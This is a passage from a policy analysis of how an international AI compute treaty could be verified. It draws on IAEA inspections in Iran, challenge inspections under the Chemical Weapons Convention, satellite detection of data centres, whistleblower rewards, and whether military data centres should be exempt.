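Satellite images have not made up for the lack of access. In February 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried. The IAEA cited the images in a request to visit, and Iran did not agree.

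If inspectors return, they can weigh the enriched uranium that is left. Finding all 440.9 kilograms would restore much of the record, but if some were missing, they would have to try to work out whether the bombing had destroyed it or Iran had moved it.

A gap at an AI site would be harder to repair. In the earlier example of a shared site, the developer's 40,000 accelerators could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A 17-month gap would leave time for about 18 such runs.

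| Claim | How soon a gap matters | What returning inspectors can recover |
|---|---|---|
| The hall holds 40,000 declared accelerators | weeks, since moving thousands takes many lorry loads | most of the record, by counting again |
| No run exceeded 10²⁶ operations | 29 days | very little without protected logs |
| The approved model is in use | minutes | only which model is running now |

The IAEA's monthly inspection interval reflects how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. By the same reasoning, inspectors would have to check the developer's hall more than once every 29 days. If Fort Bliss grows to 1.5 million accelerators, the run could finish there in under 19 hours. No schedule of visits would be frequent enough, so instruments and logs would have to keep running between visits.

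### Iran's case for refusing

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argued that the attacks had made safe access impossible and that treaty law excuses a state in that situation. He pointed out that the IAEA had stopped inspections first. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks.

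The argument is somewhat persuasive for a bombed tunnel but much less so for undamaged sites, since Iran admitted inspectors to Tehran in late 2025 and to Bushehr in 2026 despite the danger. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments told the board there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites.

The host of an AI site could make the same case, particularly after the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres. An inspection report that located a site's power feeds and cooling plant would be useful to an attacker. An agreement could allow inspectors to withdraw for, say, 30 days after an attack, but require cameras and loggers to keep running and the host to account for its chips by a fixed date. Iran's safeguards agreement requires a report on damaged facilities "without delay", but Iran has still not supplied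 one.

### Escalation took 15 months

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing. The agency's statute obliges the board to report such a finding to the UN Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) lists five occasions on which the board delayed reporting to give Iran more time. The board voted to report in September 2026, by 23 votes to three, with China, Russia and Niger against.

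The report went to the UN Security Council, which is unlikely to act on it. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours stronger pressure on Iran, expects no support for new penalties from China or Russia, which both hold vetoes (*IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026). The UN committee that oversees sanctions was already paralysed, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

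Waiting was defensible while negotiations might still have restored access, but a developer with 40,000 accelerators would not need 15 months. An AI agreement could set deadlines for responding in advance. For example, all member states might be notified if a refusal was still unresolved after seven days, and chip deliveries to the host country might stop after 30 days unless most members voted to block the penalty. This would hurt a country that imports its chips, but it would affect the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, and China, which is building its own supply, much less.

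Researchers have given little attention to how to respond when entry is refused or a site is undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the detection of a violation, and Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to future work.

### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including on a military base. The accused state can manage the inspectors' access but has no right to refuse the inspection. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. As written, this is one of the strongest inspection rights in any treaty, but no state has used it since the convention took effect in 1997 (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions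 on Frontier AI Research*).

It is hard to believe that the threat alone has deterred cheating, because Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and, according to OPCW investigators, later used chemical weapons several times.

A state has several reasons not to demand an inspection. It must present the evidence for its suspicion, which could expose a spy or a listening post. The accused state has days to clean up, and if inspectors then find nothing, it will claim they have cleared it. It may also retaliate with a demand of its own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states tend not to demand an inspection when a great power backs the violator. States can also use milder procedures. After the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 states used one in 2021 to put formal questions to Russia, and none demanded an inspection.

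All of these reasons would apply to AI. A state that suspected a hidden training run on an American or Chinese base would have to accuse one of the two strongest AI powers, probably relying on secret intelligence.

### Can a trigger replace the accuser?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a system in which no state has to accuse another to trigger an inspection. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that operators volunteered. An unexplained anomaly in a country's computing would automatically entitle inspectors to visit. The design draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, in which international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

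The proposal does not specify how sensitive the triggers should be. If the network watched 1,000 large data centres and wrongly flagged each one on 0.1% of days, the rate that Kimpson and colleagues set for their simulated power meter, it would produce about one false alarm a day. If five inspectors needed a week to resolve each alarm, the work would occupy about 40 inspectors, which is manageable for a body like the OPCW, which has roughly 100. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the work would require about 400. Grid and export data are much cruder than a meter at the site, so the higher figure may be more realistic. Recruitment would also be difficult, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior frontier AI engineers earn $500,000 or more, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

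Military sites would supply the least data. Treating missing data as an anomaly would put every air-gapped base under permanent suspicion, but ignoring it would let a host avoid inspection by switching off its meter. The parties could agree on a small compulsory data feed, such as daily energy use and a signal that the cameras are working.

An automatic trigger would make it easier to order an inspection that no state dares to request, but it would not force the inspected state to let inspectors in. Iran kept IAEA inspectors out even though the agency already had the right to routine inspections and needed no state to make an accusation. North Korea also refused entry in 1993, when the agency itself demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and within weeks it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A powerful ally could still protect the violator when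 the refusal came to a vote.

### What satellites and sales records can find

Inspectors who are refused entry, or who suspect an undeclared site, have to rely on outside evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can detect most data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 *H100-equivalents*, each matching the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A site of that size is recognisable by its cooling equipment, because it fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on such a small building.

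The table shows their estimates and the time each site would need to reach two possible training limits. The times are based on an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per H100, which is fewer than the newer accelerators in earlier examples perform.

| H100-equivalents | Appearance from outside | Detection if nobody hides it | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
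| 100,000 | very large power and cooling plant | reliable | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | cooling towers on a small building | mostly reliable | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | much harder | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | not feasible | 10 months | 79 years |

The smallest sites don't matter much for a limit of 10²⁶ operations. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, which a single container could reach within a year.

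The 10-megawatt figure rests on one study of an image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Other methods may do better. The figure also applies only if nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake or putting it inside a power plant.

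Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. But Epoch had identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Customs and bank records could narrow the search, but shell companies and domestically made chips would make both less useful.

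### What people inside may report

Someone who works at a hidden site can reveal its purpose as well as its location. Scher proposes rewards modelled on an American securities programme that pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran complained to the IAEA and stressed that the agency must keep its information confidential, so a state's reward can make a host more suspicious of neutral inspectors.

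Staff with security clearances can lawfully report concerns to fewer people. An American employee can take classified concerns to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but might commit a crime by telling an uncleared auditor. A treaty could require each state to let staff legally report to the inspectorate, although military hosts would resist.

Intelligence agencies may know more than any of these sources, but outsiders cannot easily check their claims. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies wrongly concluded that the country had chemical and biological weapons, while UN inspectors there had found no stockpiles. Outside intelligence is better used to choose where inspectors should go than to replace inspections.

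### A base hides a hall better than it hides a campus

The Army has announced the Fort Bliss project, so outsiders don't need a satellite to find it. They would have more trouble finding an additional hall hidden on the campus. A 10-megawatt hall would use 0.3% of the power of a 3-gigawatt campus, which ordinary changes in demand could easily hide, and its cooling towers would be hard to pick out among dozens of others.

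Power records are most useful when a utility sells the electricity and the load is unusual for the area. A base with its own power plant may have no utility bill for an auditor to examine, and the plant also gives off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten mention cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines as other users that can draw steady power around the clock, as a data centre does. A base may also have radar stations or laboratories that do so. Inspectors inside a site would compare its power supply with the declared chips, but this requires readings that the host controls.

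Even a perfect image of a data centre would not show what it computes. Outside evidence could support a finding that a host had built an undeclared hall, which might itself break an agreement, but not that the hall had trained a forbidden model. Some important work may leave no visible trace. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic improvements behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

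### Should an AI treaty exempt military data centres?

Governments have usually kept defence out of AI rules. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves national defence outside its scope, and the EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems. States would want a similar exemption in a treaty on computing, to protect their military secrets. Without one, the countries that matter most might never sign.

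But those are rules about how governments and companies should use AI. Arms-control treaties exist largely to inspect armed forces. New START let Russian inspectors onto American missile bases, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has no exemption for military sites. An agreement to limit dangerous training would belong with the arms-control treaties.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that a control regime must cover any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement. A broad exemption would violate that principle. The Army's hall in the earlier example could complete about three runs of 10²⁶ operations a year, and a developer could move forbidden work into it. Other states would expect this and might prepare to do the same. The case against a general exemption is stronger on the logic of the agreement, but it doesn't give governments a reason to sign.

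A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw uranium from nuclear safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, but it has to tell the IAEA how much it has withdrawn. An AI treaty could adopt a similar compromise by letting each state keep a fixed number of accelerators whose work stayed secret. Managed access would let inspectors check that number without learning what the accelerators ran.

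Under a cap of 3,000 accelerators, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than a year. The cap might still allow a good deal of military work. Cankaya and colleagues assume a rate of 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator in a busy cluster. At that rate, a dozen accelerators could handle all the work of the Pentagon system that runs Grok, and at a hundredth of that rate, the work would take about 1,200. The cap would be too low if the Army wanted to train its own frontier models or took even 1% of a 1.5-million-accelerator campus, which would be 15,000 accelerators.

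A cap would also have to apply to the combined total across a state's exempt halls, or the state could split a forbidden run among them. Undeclared halls would still worry other states, since a hidden site near the limit of satellite detection could hold more than three times as many chips as the cap allowed.
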